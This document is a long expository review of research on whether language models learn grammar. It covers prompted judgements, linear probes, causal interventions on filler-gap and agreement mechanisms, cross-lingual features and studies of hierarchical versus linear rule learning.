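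The model failed on other sentences known to mislead people too. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what is being compared. It also accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which has three subjects but only two verbs. English readers tend to find such sentences easier than the complete versions with three verbs. Murphy and colleagues didn't test human participants, so it isn't clear how much worse the model did than an ordinary reader would have.

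In their reply to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald object to the "glart" question in particular. They point out that it doesn't say whether the new verb takes an object, or whether its subject pleases or is pleased, and say that even as professional linguists they weren't sure how to answer. They still tried it on the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude in early 2026 and thought the answers were excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues had intended, and added that the answer might be different for another kind of verb.

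This is one question put to two models, and Futrell and Mahowald say they don't generally endorse testing models this way. The string they print has five words, while the original had six, so they may not have run the same item. Both strings are ungrammatical on the intended reading, because the six-word one has an extra noun and the five-word one has the wrong ending on its main verb.

Murphy and colleagues' requests for ungrammatical sentences are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on an invented word. The team asked o3-mini for a complex sentence that was unmistakably ungrammatical, and it wrote one that was bizarre in meaning but grammatical. Lupyan found the same weakness in base models.

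Murphy and colleagues' other example is doubtful. When they asked for a sentence that broke a rule of syntax, the model gave "Who did who see?", which they marked as a failure because they considered it a normal question. Many syntacticians would call it ungrammatical. Textbooks commonly cite the similar question "What did who buy?" as ungrammatical, and the researchers concede that the model had a point about questions with two question words.

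### Explaining the rule before judging

Scheinberg and colleagues asked whether models fail at judgements because they don't know a rule or because they don't apply it. They give this example, in which only the first sentence is grammatical:

- "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes."
- "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes."

In statements, "ever" needs a word such as "nobody" or "only", as in "Nobody ever complains". That word has to apply to the part of the sentence that contains "ever". In the second sentence, "only" is inside the phrase about Danielle, so it doesn't apply to the part with "ever". A linear rule that requires "only" to come somewhere before "ever" would accept both sentences, so the pair tests for a hierarchical rule.

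Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) chose the wrong sentence. It paraphrased both sentences, noted that both contained "only" and "ever", decided that both were grammatical, and picked the second as clearer. Scheinberg and colleagues often saw models paraphrase or translate the sentences and lose the detail that made one of them ungrammatical. This is close to semantic imitation, since the model was comparing the sentences' meanings instead of checking their form.

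They tried a remedy called grammar prompting. A strong model first wrote a short explanation of the rule for a beginner. The researchers then put that explanation before each pair and asked for a judgement. The table gives the accuracy of two OpenAI models, both now out of date, on the harder types in BLiMP.

| Material in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of an unrelated rule | 64% | 76% |
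| Explanations of all the rules together | 61% | 78% |
| Explanation of the relevant rule | 73% | 90% |

GPT-4o reached 95% when it also reasoned in writing before answering. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 99% on the types involving words like "ever". But explanations made no difference to GPT-3.5 on the rules for words such as "himself", and its accuracy fell on some types.

The middle row matches what Zhang and colleagues found for Zhuang. A model given a whole set of rules did little better than one given an irrelevant rule, so the difficulty was again finding the right rule.

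Reasoning without an explanation could make the models much less accurate. In Chinese, questions that use "haishi" to offer a choice between two things can't also contain "ma", the particle that marks a yes-or-no question. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-3.5 chose the correct sentence 17% of the time, a small Claude model 31% and a Llama model 9%. Scores that far below 50% mean that the models detected the difference but tended to choose the wrong sentence, perhaps because "ma" makes a sentence look more like a question. With the explanation, they were nearly perfect.

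These results show that a model can apply a stated rule to new sentences, but they don't show whether it already knew the rule. The model that wrote each explanation had been shown the name of the contrast and sample pairs with the good and bad sentences marked, so its explanation reflected the researchers' answers as well as its own knowledge. A stricter test would ask the model to work out which rule a pair tests without being told.

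Researchers have published few prompted judgements from the strongest models of late 2026. The best evidence on recent models is still M-GATE, where even the top model in August 2026 scored far below perfect on deliberately hard items. On the easier English pairs, GPT-4o already scored close to the maximum two years earlier, so those pairs no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

### Outside English

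Most of this evidence is about English, including the 80 sentences that began the dispute and all of Murphy and colleagues' examples. Wang and colleagues measured how well string probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in six other languages, using base models from 2024. They divided the log probability by the sentence's length. The table shows two of their models. Only the Dutch and Chinese collections contain pairs.

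| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, AUC | Gemma 2 9B, pairs | Gemma 2 9B, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | – | 0.65 | – | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 84% | 0.62 | 86% | 0.63 |
| Italian | – | 0.61 | – | 0.56 |
| Russian | – | 0.46 | – | 0.47 |
| Japanese | – | 0.59 | – | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 65% | 0.57 | 62% | 0.58 |

The effect of pairing is clear in Dutch, where Gemma 2 picked the right sentence in 86% of pairs but was close to chance when the same sentences were mixed together. In Russian, an ungrammatical sentence was slightly more likely than a grammatical one to get the higher score. The Chinese result is weak even with pairs. But Scheinberg and colleagues got a Llama 3.3 model to choose correctly in 82% of the Chinese pairs they tested just by asking it, without any explanation. The models and the selection of pairs differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they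 are a reason not to assume that asking a model always underestimates it.

One of the 25 commentaries in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* argues that Futrell and Mahowald's parallels between language models and human language rest mainly on models' performance in English. It points to failures in Icelandic that their article barely mentions. Icelandic has rich case endings and relatively little text online, so a model has more to learn from fewer examples.

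Futrell and Mahowald accept the criticism and call for more multilingual work, but they see the weakness as a current limit and warn against assuming that the state of research in 2026 is "as good as it gets". More text and better models may well close the gap, as they largely have for English. Until then, the claim that models have learned grammar applies only to a few widely written languages.

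## Do models represent grammar separately from meaning and likelihood?

The probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on grammar and everything else that makes the sentence likely, and a prompted judgement depends on how the model interprets the question. Researchers can avoid both problems by examining the model's activations. If a model represents grammar separately, its activations should differ between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a way that meaning and likelihood can't explain.

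### How a linear probe works

A model's activations for the last token of a sentence, usually the full stop, draw on all the words before it. Researchers collect these activations for many sentences already marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, then fit a classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Researchers choose this restriction because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself from the words, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

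The simplest version is the mass-mean probe, which needs only two averages. Let μ₁ be the average activations for the grammatical sentences and μ₀ the average for the ungrammatical ones. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

For a new sentence with activations x, measured from the overall average, the score is:

score(x) = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ · x means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The probe classifies the sentence as grammatical if the score is above 0.5, which happens when θ · x is positive.

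Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for grammatical sentences and (1, 1) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). A new sentence at (2.5, 4) differs from the overall average by (0.5, 3), so θ · x is 1 and the score is 0.73, which counts as grammatical. The second number has no effect because its average is the same for both groups.

A logistic probe also adds up weighted activations, but training searches for the weights that best separate the two groups. It is usually more accurate than a mass-mean probe, but more likely to rely on an accidental difference between the groups.

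### Training on broken sentences

Wang and colleagues, whose string probability scores for six languages appear in the previous section, also trained logistic probes on the same models. They wanted to test the probes on sentences that linguists had marked, so they made their own training material. They took 50,000 English sentences from newspaper articles and old books and damaged a copy of each in one of three ways:

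- inserting one to five random words
- deleting one to five words
- shuffling five neighbouring words, which turned "Have you been reading Spencer?" into "you reading Spencer Have been?"

Wang and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a sample, and it rejected about 94% of the damaged sentences.

Few people make mistakes like these, but the probes also worked on the much subtler errors in BLiMP. With Gemma 2 9B (2024), the probe gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in 88% of the pairs, compared with 75% for string probability. When Wang and colleagues mixed all the sentences together, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for string probability, where 0.5 is guessing.

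The same probe, trained only on English, also worked to some extent in other languages. The table compares the probe with string probability in Gemma 2 9B.

| Language | Measure | String probability | English-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | AUC | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | AUC | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Dutch | Pairs correct | 86% | 84% |
| Italian | AUC | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | AUC | 0.47 | 0.65 |
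| Japanese | AUC | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | AUC | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Chinese | Pairs correct | 62% | 75% |

The probe was less accurate than string probability on the Dutch pairs, and the same was true in all three of the other models tested, by 6 to 9 percentage points. String probability is well suited to minimal pairs, and the probe does better mostly when comparing unrelated sentences. Even in English, string probability was more accurate on some kinds of pair. In all six models, it was more accurate than the probe on pairs that involve leaving out a repeated noun, such as the correct "Ann broke one red cup and Bob broke two" and the incorrect "Ann broke one cup and Bob broke two red".

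These scores are also far from separating grammatical and ungrammatical sentences cleanly. In Russian, the probe ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one only 65% of the time. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English one, probably because the models had read far more English.

### Grammar without plausibility

The damaged training sentences made less sense than the originals as well as being ungrammatical, so the probe might have learned to detect nonsense. Wang and colleagues checked this with pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was substantially worse than string probability at picking the more plausible sentence.

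This result is direct evidence against pure semantic imitation. The probe was good at spotting grammatical errors that leave the meaning clear and poor at spotting implausible sentences. If activations reflected only how much sense a sentence makes, the probe could have learned only that from the damaged text, and it would have shown the opposite pattern.

A weaker version of semantic imitation is still possible, in which a model contains information about form but relies mostly on meaning when it writes. Wang and colleagues also did not test languages with very little text, where semantic imitation is most plausible.

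The probe's scores were also only loosely correlated with string probability, at 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP across the six models. Adding string probability as an input didn't consistently improve the probe. But when Wang and colleagues trained a second probe to estimate string probability from the same activations, it accounted for 51% to 73% of the variation. So the activations contain both kinds of information, and a simple classifier can separate them. The model doesn't necessarily store them in separate places, though. A probe restricted to about ten well-chosen activations still worked well, and one restricted to random activations also worked, though less well, which suggests that information about grammar is spread widely.

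### Ruling out other explanations

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (July 2026), Li and Kim applied mass-mean probes to 25 models from five families, including GPT-2 and Qwen3, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They fitted the first probe to sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, rather than to damaged text, and tested it on the 67 types of contrast in BLiMP.

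A probe counted as successful on a type if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The smallest model's probe succeeded on 13% of the types and the largest model's on 94%. Success depended heavily on size, as one would expect if models learn grammar gradually from prediction.

Five points is a low threshold, however. In the five models with the strongest results, accuracy averaged about 67% in English and 61% in other languages, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal appears reliably, which fits Li and Kim's claim that models encode grammaticality "robustly", but it is weak. This may be partly because Li and Kim used only the last layer of each model, whereas Wang and colleagues found the middle layers best.

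The study's main contribution is its controls. To test whether the probes were detecting probability rather than grammaticality, Li and Kim reversed the usual relation between them by fitting probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that tracked probability should then have failed on new sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

A probe fitted to one type of error worked somewhat better on another type if the two sets of sentences were similar in length and had words in common. Accuracy stayed well above guessing after the researchers subtracted these effects.

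To test plausibility, Li and Kim used sentences in which the verb and its object don't belong together, as in "a table ate an idea." Probes fitted to plausible sentences lost only about one point of accuracy, on average, when judging the grammar of these implausible ones. Li and Kim also fitted probes to tell plausible events from implausible ones, and true statements from false ones. Only about 11% of these probes succeeded at judging grammar, compared with 56% of the probes fitted to one type of grammatical error and tested on others.

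The 11% shows that there is some overlap. A mass-mean probe is a single direction, so Li and Kim could remove the overlap by subtraction. If φ is the direction for truth or plausibility, the corrected probe is:

θ′ = θ − ((θ · φ) / (φ · φ)) φ

This leaves the part of θ that is unrelated to φ. The corrected probes did about as well as the originals. As a check on the method, the researchers subtracted the average direction of other grammar probes in the same way, and accuracy fell to chance. These results are good evidence that the probes detect something other than plausibility or truth, and that the different types of error have something in common.

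The probes also detected errors at the word where they occurred. "These dogs likes to jump" has no error until "likes". Probes fitted to the activations at that word could detect the error, while probes fitted to the word before could not. Li and Kim also fitted probes to English and tested them on French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Mandarin. In the two Llama models, these probes succeeded nearly as often as probes fitted to the language being tested, but in Qwen3 4B and one version of OLMo they succeeded much less often. The signal for grammar that is common to several languages is therefore much weaker in some models than in others.

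### Form and meaning

An earlier study, *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024), compared probes for form with probes for meaning. The researchers prompted models and compared string probabilities, much as a psychologist studies language by asking people questions. They also trained probes on the models' activations, much as a neurolinguist records brain activity. They tested the basic and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are now well out of date.

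On English syntax, the probes scored 97%, prompting scored 56%, and string probability fell in between. Further training to follow instructions raised prompting scores on form but barely changed the probes' scores, which suggests that it taught the models to answer questions about grammar but added little to their knowledge of it.

He and colleagues also found that form was easier to detect than meaning in all six models, and that probes for form came close to their best accuracy in earlier layers than probes for meaning did. They conclude that models master form earlier and better than meaning. This is the opposite of semantic imitation and agrees with the linguists Capone and Lenci, who regard language models as models of form.

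The comparison isn't fair, though. The sentences for form were minimal pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". The sentences for meaning were pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture", which test knowledge about kitchen tools. Someone can understand the sentence about the cup without knowing whether it is true. So the study shows only that models represent grammatical errors more clearly than facts about objects.

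The 97% also needs careful interpretation, because He and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on sentences of the same type, many of which a program had built from templates. The probe could have relied on words that happened to go with the errors. As a control, they replaced each sentence's activations with random numbers and marked the real score down if the probe still did better than chance. This control can't detect reliance on particular words, because random numbers contain no information about words. Wang and colleagues' 88% is better evidence of general grammatical information, because their probe was not trained on BLiMP or any errors like those in it.

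### Information a model may not use

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and recent work on other subjects suggests that this is common. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the best direction for detecting whether a statement is true, or a text positive, with the best direction for pushing a model towards such output. The two differed in 59 of 60 cases. Pushing worked best along directions close to the difference between the averages, the direction a mass-mean probe uses. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) confined probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. The probes detected concepts about as well as before, and pushing along their directions had a larger effect, by a median of 17% to 118% depending on the model.

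Even pushing along the difference between averages doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines which instruction a model follows when two conflict. The difference between averages separated the cases best, but pushing along it moved the model's behaviour only from 0.13 to 0.16 on the study's scale, while pushing along a different direction moved it to 0.53.

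Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and Kim changed any activations, so their results show that models contain information about grammaticality, but not whether models use it. Studies that do change activations have so far focused on particular constructions.

### Questions, relative clauses and clefts

In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" stands for the person liked, although it comes before "liked". Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked" a gap. The sentence can end at "liked", but "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so it needs an object such as "him". Relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("it was the boy that the man liked") also have a filler and a gap, and most linguistic theories treat these constructions as having much the same structure.

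Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether models do too. They used Pythia models from 2023 with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method is a finer version of activation patching. Instead of replacing all the activations at a given point, they replaced only the component along one direction, a:

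new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a

Here b stands for the activations from the sentence with "that", s for those from the sentence with "who", and a has length 1. A training procedure searches for the direction that makes the model predict a full stop after "I know that the man liked", as it would if "that" were "who".

The researchers then tried the direction on constructions they had left out of the search. For example, a direction found without any clefts should also create a gap in a cleft if the model handles clefts the same way as the other constructions. They tested seven constructions, and the effect carried over. In sentences with one clause, it was significantly larger than in two controls, one of them subject–verb agreement, at every position tested.

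The transfer was uneven in ways that an abstract rule doesn't predict. It was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, even within the same construction. Mechanisms tended to transfer from common constructions to rare ones that resembled them. A direction found in sentences with one clause worked only weakly in sentences with two, such as "I know who the boy said that the man liked", although the effect recovered towards the last verb. These results fit partial, pattern-based knowledge better than a single rule, though Boguraev and colleagues point out that people's behaviour isn't perfectly regular either.

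A direction found by training may also reflect the sentences used to find it. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, repeated the method with a wider vocabulary and found that the learned directions failed on sentences with new words. They relied instead on ordinary activation patching, which requires no training and gave similar results for old and new words.

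Researchers found that three of the 128 attention heads in Pythia 1B were largely responsible for linking a filler to its gap. The same three heads mattered in questions, relative clauses, clefts and the other constructions tested. Larger Pythia models and two 2025 Gemma 3 models also had a small set of heads shared across constructions.

To test whether the heads mattered outside their own test sentences, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and ran BLiMP. With one exception, accuracy on filler–gap pairs rose or stayed level, mainly staying level where it was already near the maximum. Accuracy also improved for verbs separated from their subject by a phrase or clause, but not for words like "himself" or "ever". The heads may therefore help connect distant words more generally.

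The same study found no shared mechanism for "any" and "ever". For example, different layers and heads mattered after "no" than after "if". Yet Wang and colleagues' probe on Gemma 2 9B chose correctly in 91% of sentence pairs testing these words. The two studies used different models, but together their results suggest that one probe can detect the outcome of several separate computations. A general signal for "ungrammatical" is therefore weak evidence that a model has a single way of checking grammar.

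### Shared across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, both from 2024, for features that represent number, gender and tense in many languages at once. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set.

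The researchers trained probes for each grammatical category in each of 23 languages, then identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe. For the same category, languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the probes' accuracy in Llama 3 fell to 61%, near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

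The probes may depend on different features from those the model uses. So Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising the feature for plural, for instance, should turn a singular into a plural in any of these languages. Changing one feature was often enough to change the intended grammatical category, and other categories rarely changed with it. But for some categories one feature was not enough, and the researchers had to set features to values far higher than normal, which sometimes produced gibberish. Some features with a strong effect on the probes also had little effect on what the model wrote.

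In August 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues applied the one-direction method to 15 languages in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters (*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*). For example, they found the direction that switches an English verb from "is" to "are" after "The man near the cabinet", then applied it to the Italian "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" to see whether the verb changed from "è" to "sono". They did the same for the gender of pronouns and for questions with a missing object.

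In all four models, a direction from one language had a significantly larger effect in the others than in controls with unrelated words or constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. The amount of training text in a language mattered less, though the researchers had few languages for that comparison. Similar languages also share vocabulary and pieces of words, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of these from those of syntax.

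Kumon and Yanaka's warning about learned directions also applies here. The researchers tested their directions with new words after the same sentence openings, and the effect mostly held, but the sentences still came from templates.

This sharing across languages has limits. In the translation experiments with French and Dutch, the attention heads that responded to word order behaved differently even in languages with the same order. Models may represent number and gender in a common way across languages, but not the position of an adjective.

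### How one circuit develops

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most complete account of a grammatical mechanism so far. It traces how Pythia models learn subject–verb agreement. Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training, so researchers can examine each stage. The study used a model with 1 billion parameters and ten versions of a smaller one that differ only in their random starting point.

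The models learned agreement early. After 512 training steps, they always chose a singular verb. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the larger model chose the correct verb for both phrases in 99% of pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". By the end of training, this had fallen slightly to 95%, and the remaining errors were in sentences where the noun closer to the verb differed in number from the subject.

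The mechanism kept changing after the behaviour had settled. In the larger model, two attention heads at first carried the subject's number to the verb, but by step 18,000 a different head did most of this. In most of the models, the number of neurons needed (units in each layer that respond to patterns in the activations) also fell during training. Minimal-pair tests at step 2,000 and at the end of training would have given nearly the same score, even though the mechanisms were different.

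Yao and colleagues reduced the final mechanism in the larger model to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plurals. The head carries this information to the place where the verb will come, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb there.

They measured the circuit's importance in two ways. Normally, the log of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's averaged 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable if the logarithms are natural. When they replaced the circuit's activity with its average, the figure fell by 78% to 0.76, which makes the right verb about twice as probable. They then gave the circuit its activity from the other sentence in the pair, so that a singular subject came with the activity for a plural one. The figure became −2.29, which makes the wrong verb about ten times as probable.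 This drop from 3.48 is 83% of the change that replacing the subject itself would produce.

The researchers had found the circuit using only sentences like the one about the cabinet. It worked almost as well on others.

| Sentences | Loss when the circuit is averaged out | Change when the circuit is swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase between subject and verb | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause describing the subject ("the key that opens...") | 86% | 89% |
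| Relative clause with its own subject ("the key that the man lost...") | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

This comes close to the test that Millière proposed for subject–verb agreement. Surface imitation can't easily explain the result, because the same few components control the verb's form across different words and constructions.

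The circuit is still only one mechanism for one rule of English, agreement, in a small model from 2023. Yao and colleagues chose some of its neurons by hand, and other parts of the model carry some of the same information. The circuit also failed when they added an adverb to their test sentences, although adverbs don't affect agreement. The model may use a different mechanism for those sentences. A grammar also has to cover case, word order, pronouns and the other rules speakers follow, and nobody has yet traced circuits for more than a few of these.

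## Do models learn structural rules, or shortcuts from word order and meaning?

The agreement circuit in Pythia shows how one model applies a rule of English, but not why the model learned that rule when a simpler one would have fitted most sentences in its training text. Linguists have long argued about the same puzzle in children, usually with yes-or-no questions as their example.

English turns "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?" by a hierarchical rule: the "is" of the main clause moves to the front, whatever comes before it. A learner who had met only short sentences could conclude that the first "is" moves. That linear rule would turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" instead of the correct "Is the man who is tall happy?"

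Children settle on the hierarchical rule. Chomsky argued in the 1970s that they may never hear a sentence that rules out the linear rule, so they must be born with a constraint that makes rules depend on structure. Critics reply that children do hear such sentences, or that a learner could reach the right rule without the constraint. Neural networks have no such constraint built in, so researchers can use them to test whether it is necessary.

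### From small networks to pre-trained models

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained 1,200 small recurrent networks of six designs to copy sentences and turn them into questions, using a fragment of English with 66 words. Every question in the training data fitted both a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Sentences like "My walrus that will eat can giggle", for which the two rules produce different questions, appeared only in the copying task. The researchers then had the networks turn these sentences into questions and checked the first word, which was "can" if the network had followed the hierarchical rule and "will" if it had followed the linear one.

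Futrell and Mahowald write that these networks ended up with a linear rule, which is true of most of them. Plain GRU networks moved the first auxiliary (helping verb) almost every time, as did most LSTM networks. But GRUs with attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at earlier words, strongly preferred the correct auxiliary. All six designs did better when the auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("does" and "do" instead of "can"), since agreement gives a further clue to sentence structure. Even the best design got only about 13% of the new questions exactly right.

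Probes could usually identify the main auxiliary from the networks' internal summary of a sentence, even in designs that moved the wrong auxiliary. Those networks learned the linear rule even though their summaries contained the structural information.

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, ran a similar test on T5 and BART, which turn one text into another, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. These models had already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text and were then trained further on 100,000 ambiguous examples. The researchers also tested passives. "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail" should become "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns", but a linear rule that moves the second noun gives "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses". They chose odd meanings so that familiar word combinations would not help.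 The table shows how often each model moved the correct word.

| Model | Questions, English | Questions, German | Passives, English | Passives, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pre-training | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, no pre-training | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

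The networks without pre-training nearly always followed the linear rule when they made errors. The pre-trained models mostly followed the hierarchical rule, although mBART was unreliable on English questions. These results don't refute Chomsky's argument about children, because pre-training exposed the models to far more language than any child hears, probably including questions that rule out the linear rule.

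### Why predicting every word helps

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, went back to networks without pre-training and changed what they had to predict. Futrell and Mahowald cite the 2025 version of this study as evidence that the question data McCoy and colleagues used can lead to the hierarchical rule when the training objective is more realistic. In the earlier experiments a network saw the statement, and the training procedure scored only its question. A language model has to predict every word of both. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the statement, a marker that requests a question, and the question come to 21 tokens:

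Language modelling: loss = −Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 21

Question only: the same sum, for i = 12 to 21

The researchers compared five training objectives on five tasks, using transformers with about 12 to 25 million parameters. Only language modelling led to high scores on all five tasks. Transformers trained this way moved the correct auxiliary in English questions 76% of the time, averaged over five runs, though some runs reached 100% and others fell well short. GRUs trained to predict every word also learned the hierarchical rule, so changing the objective mattered more than switching to transformers.

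Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule is the simpler one for a system that has to predict whole sentences. "The dogs that do wait" can be a subject or an object. A hierarchical grammar describes this type of phrase once and uses it in both places, while a linear grammar has to describe it twice. To make the idea precise, they compared grammars by a standard formula from probability theory:

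P(grammar | text) ∝ P(text | grammar) × P(grammar)

A grammar scores higher if it makes the training sentences likely, which raises P(text | grammar), and if it is short, which raises P(grammar). Transformers tended to follow the hierarchical rule when a hierarchical grammar scored higher than a linear one, and did not learn it in a case where the linear grammar scored higher. The evidence is a correlation over a few small artificial datasets, but it explains how a learner could prefer structure without an inborn constraint favouring it.

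The linear rule remained in these networks. Ahuja and colleagues took a network partway through training that got 30% of the deciding questions right, and searched for attention heads to switch off. Removing one set of heads left a subnetwork that got all of the questions right, while removing a different set left one that got none right but still handled ordinary sentences perfectly. The researchers could find both subnetworks until the end of training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork.

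Ordinary text contains many sentences that rule out simple linear rules, so a large language model should be less likely than these networks to keep them. Shortcuts are more likely to persist in constructions where sentences that rule them out are rare.

### Ratings of questions and gaps

Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 (2023) and the largest Llama 3 model (2024) to rate English and Norwegian sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rated all the English questions correctly. The ungrammatical example Johnsen prints is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" The linear rule would not produce this question, because "had" is not in the statement "The boy who is crying will go outside". Moving the first auxiliary, as that rule does, gives "Is the boy who crying will go outside?" A model could reject Johnsen's example because "had" and "will go"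 don't fit together, without knowing which auxiliary should move.

Even with the right comparison sentence, a system that only counted word pairs could prefer the correct question, because "who crying" is a rare pair. Mueller and colleagues give this as a reason for having models produce the question instead of judging it.

Johnsen also tested parasitic gaps, which linguists consider strong evidence for structure. In "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?", the gaps after "to" and "in" both stand for the organization. The gap after "in" is parasitic, meaning it is only possible because of the other one. "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" is fine, but "Which organization did you donate money to it because you believed in?" is not.

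The gaps can also come in the opposite order. In "the kind of dog which everyone who owns often takes to the vet", the parasitic gap comes first, after "owns". Filling it ("who owns it") is fine, but filling the second gap ("takes it to the vet") is a mistake. A rule based only on which gap comes first would fail on one of the two types. GPT-4 was close to perfect on the English sentences. However, Johnsen marks every version with a filled gap as ungrammatical when describing the method, but treats filling the parasitic gap as acceptable when discussing the results, so it is unclear what counted as a correct answer.

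The models did worse on questions that leave a gap in each of two joined clauses, such as "Which book did John read and Mary review?" GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones for 83% of the English items and 29% of the Norwegian ones.

Johnsen takes the results as evidence that models are sensitive to structure, but warns against concluding that they contain the syntax trees linguists draw. Linguists also infer trees from people's judgements, because one tree explains many judgements at once. But several mechanisms can produce the same ratings, and a model that has read billions of sentences has had more opportunity than a person to learn separate cues for separate constructions. Evidence for an internal structure has to come from changing the model's internal state, as in the work on agreement.

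### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

Models can also rely too much on form. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) examines the order of parts of speech in a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. The nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same pattern, so a model that has linked the pattern to questions about countries may still answer "France".

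To test this, the researchers trained three OLMo 2 models (2024–2025), with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on about 21,600 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. For example, facts about countries took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They then reworded the prompts or moved a fact into the pattern for another kind of fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

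| Wording of the prompt | 1 billion, usual pattern | 1 billion, other subject's pattern | 13 billion, usual pattern | 13 billion, other subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase in a new pattern | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

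Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference, but moving a fact into another subject's part-of-speech pattern cut accuracy by about half. The models followed the form of the prompt and largely ignored its meaning, which is the reverse of semantic imitation. Following a sequence of parts of speech isn't knowledge of grammar either, because the sequence is a linear pattern with no phrases in it.

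Zewe's MIT News article about the study reports that models often gave the correct answer "even when the question was complete nonsense". In these results, that was true for questions with antonyms, but random words reduced accuracy to between 13% and 24%. The models needed some familiar vocabulary as well as the pattern. Some people would also answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?", assuming the wording was a mistake.

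The training data also encouraged the shortcut. The researchers kept the sentences vague about the relationship between X and Y, so the pattern was one of the few clues to which fact was the right response to a prompt. The experiment shows that a model will use such a clue, but not how often such clues appear in ordinary text.

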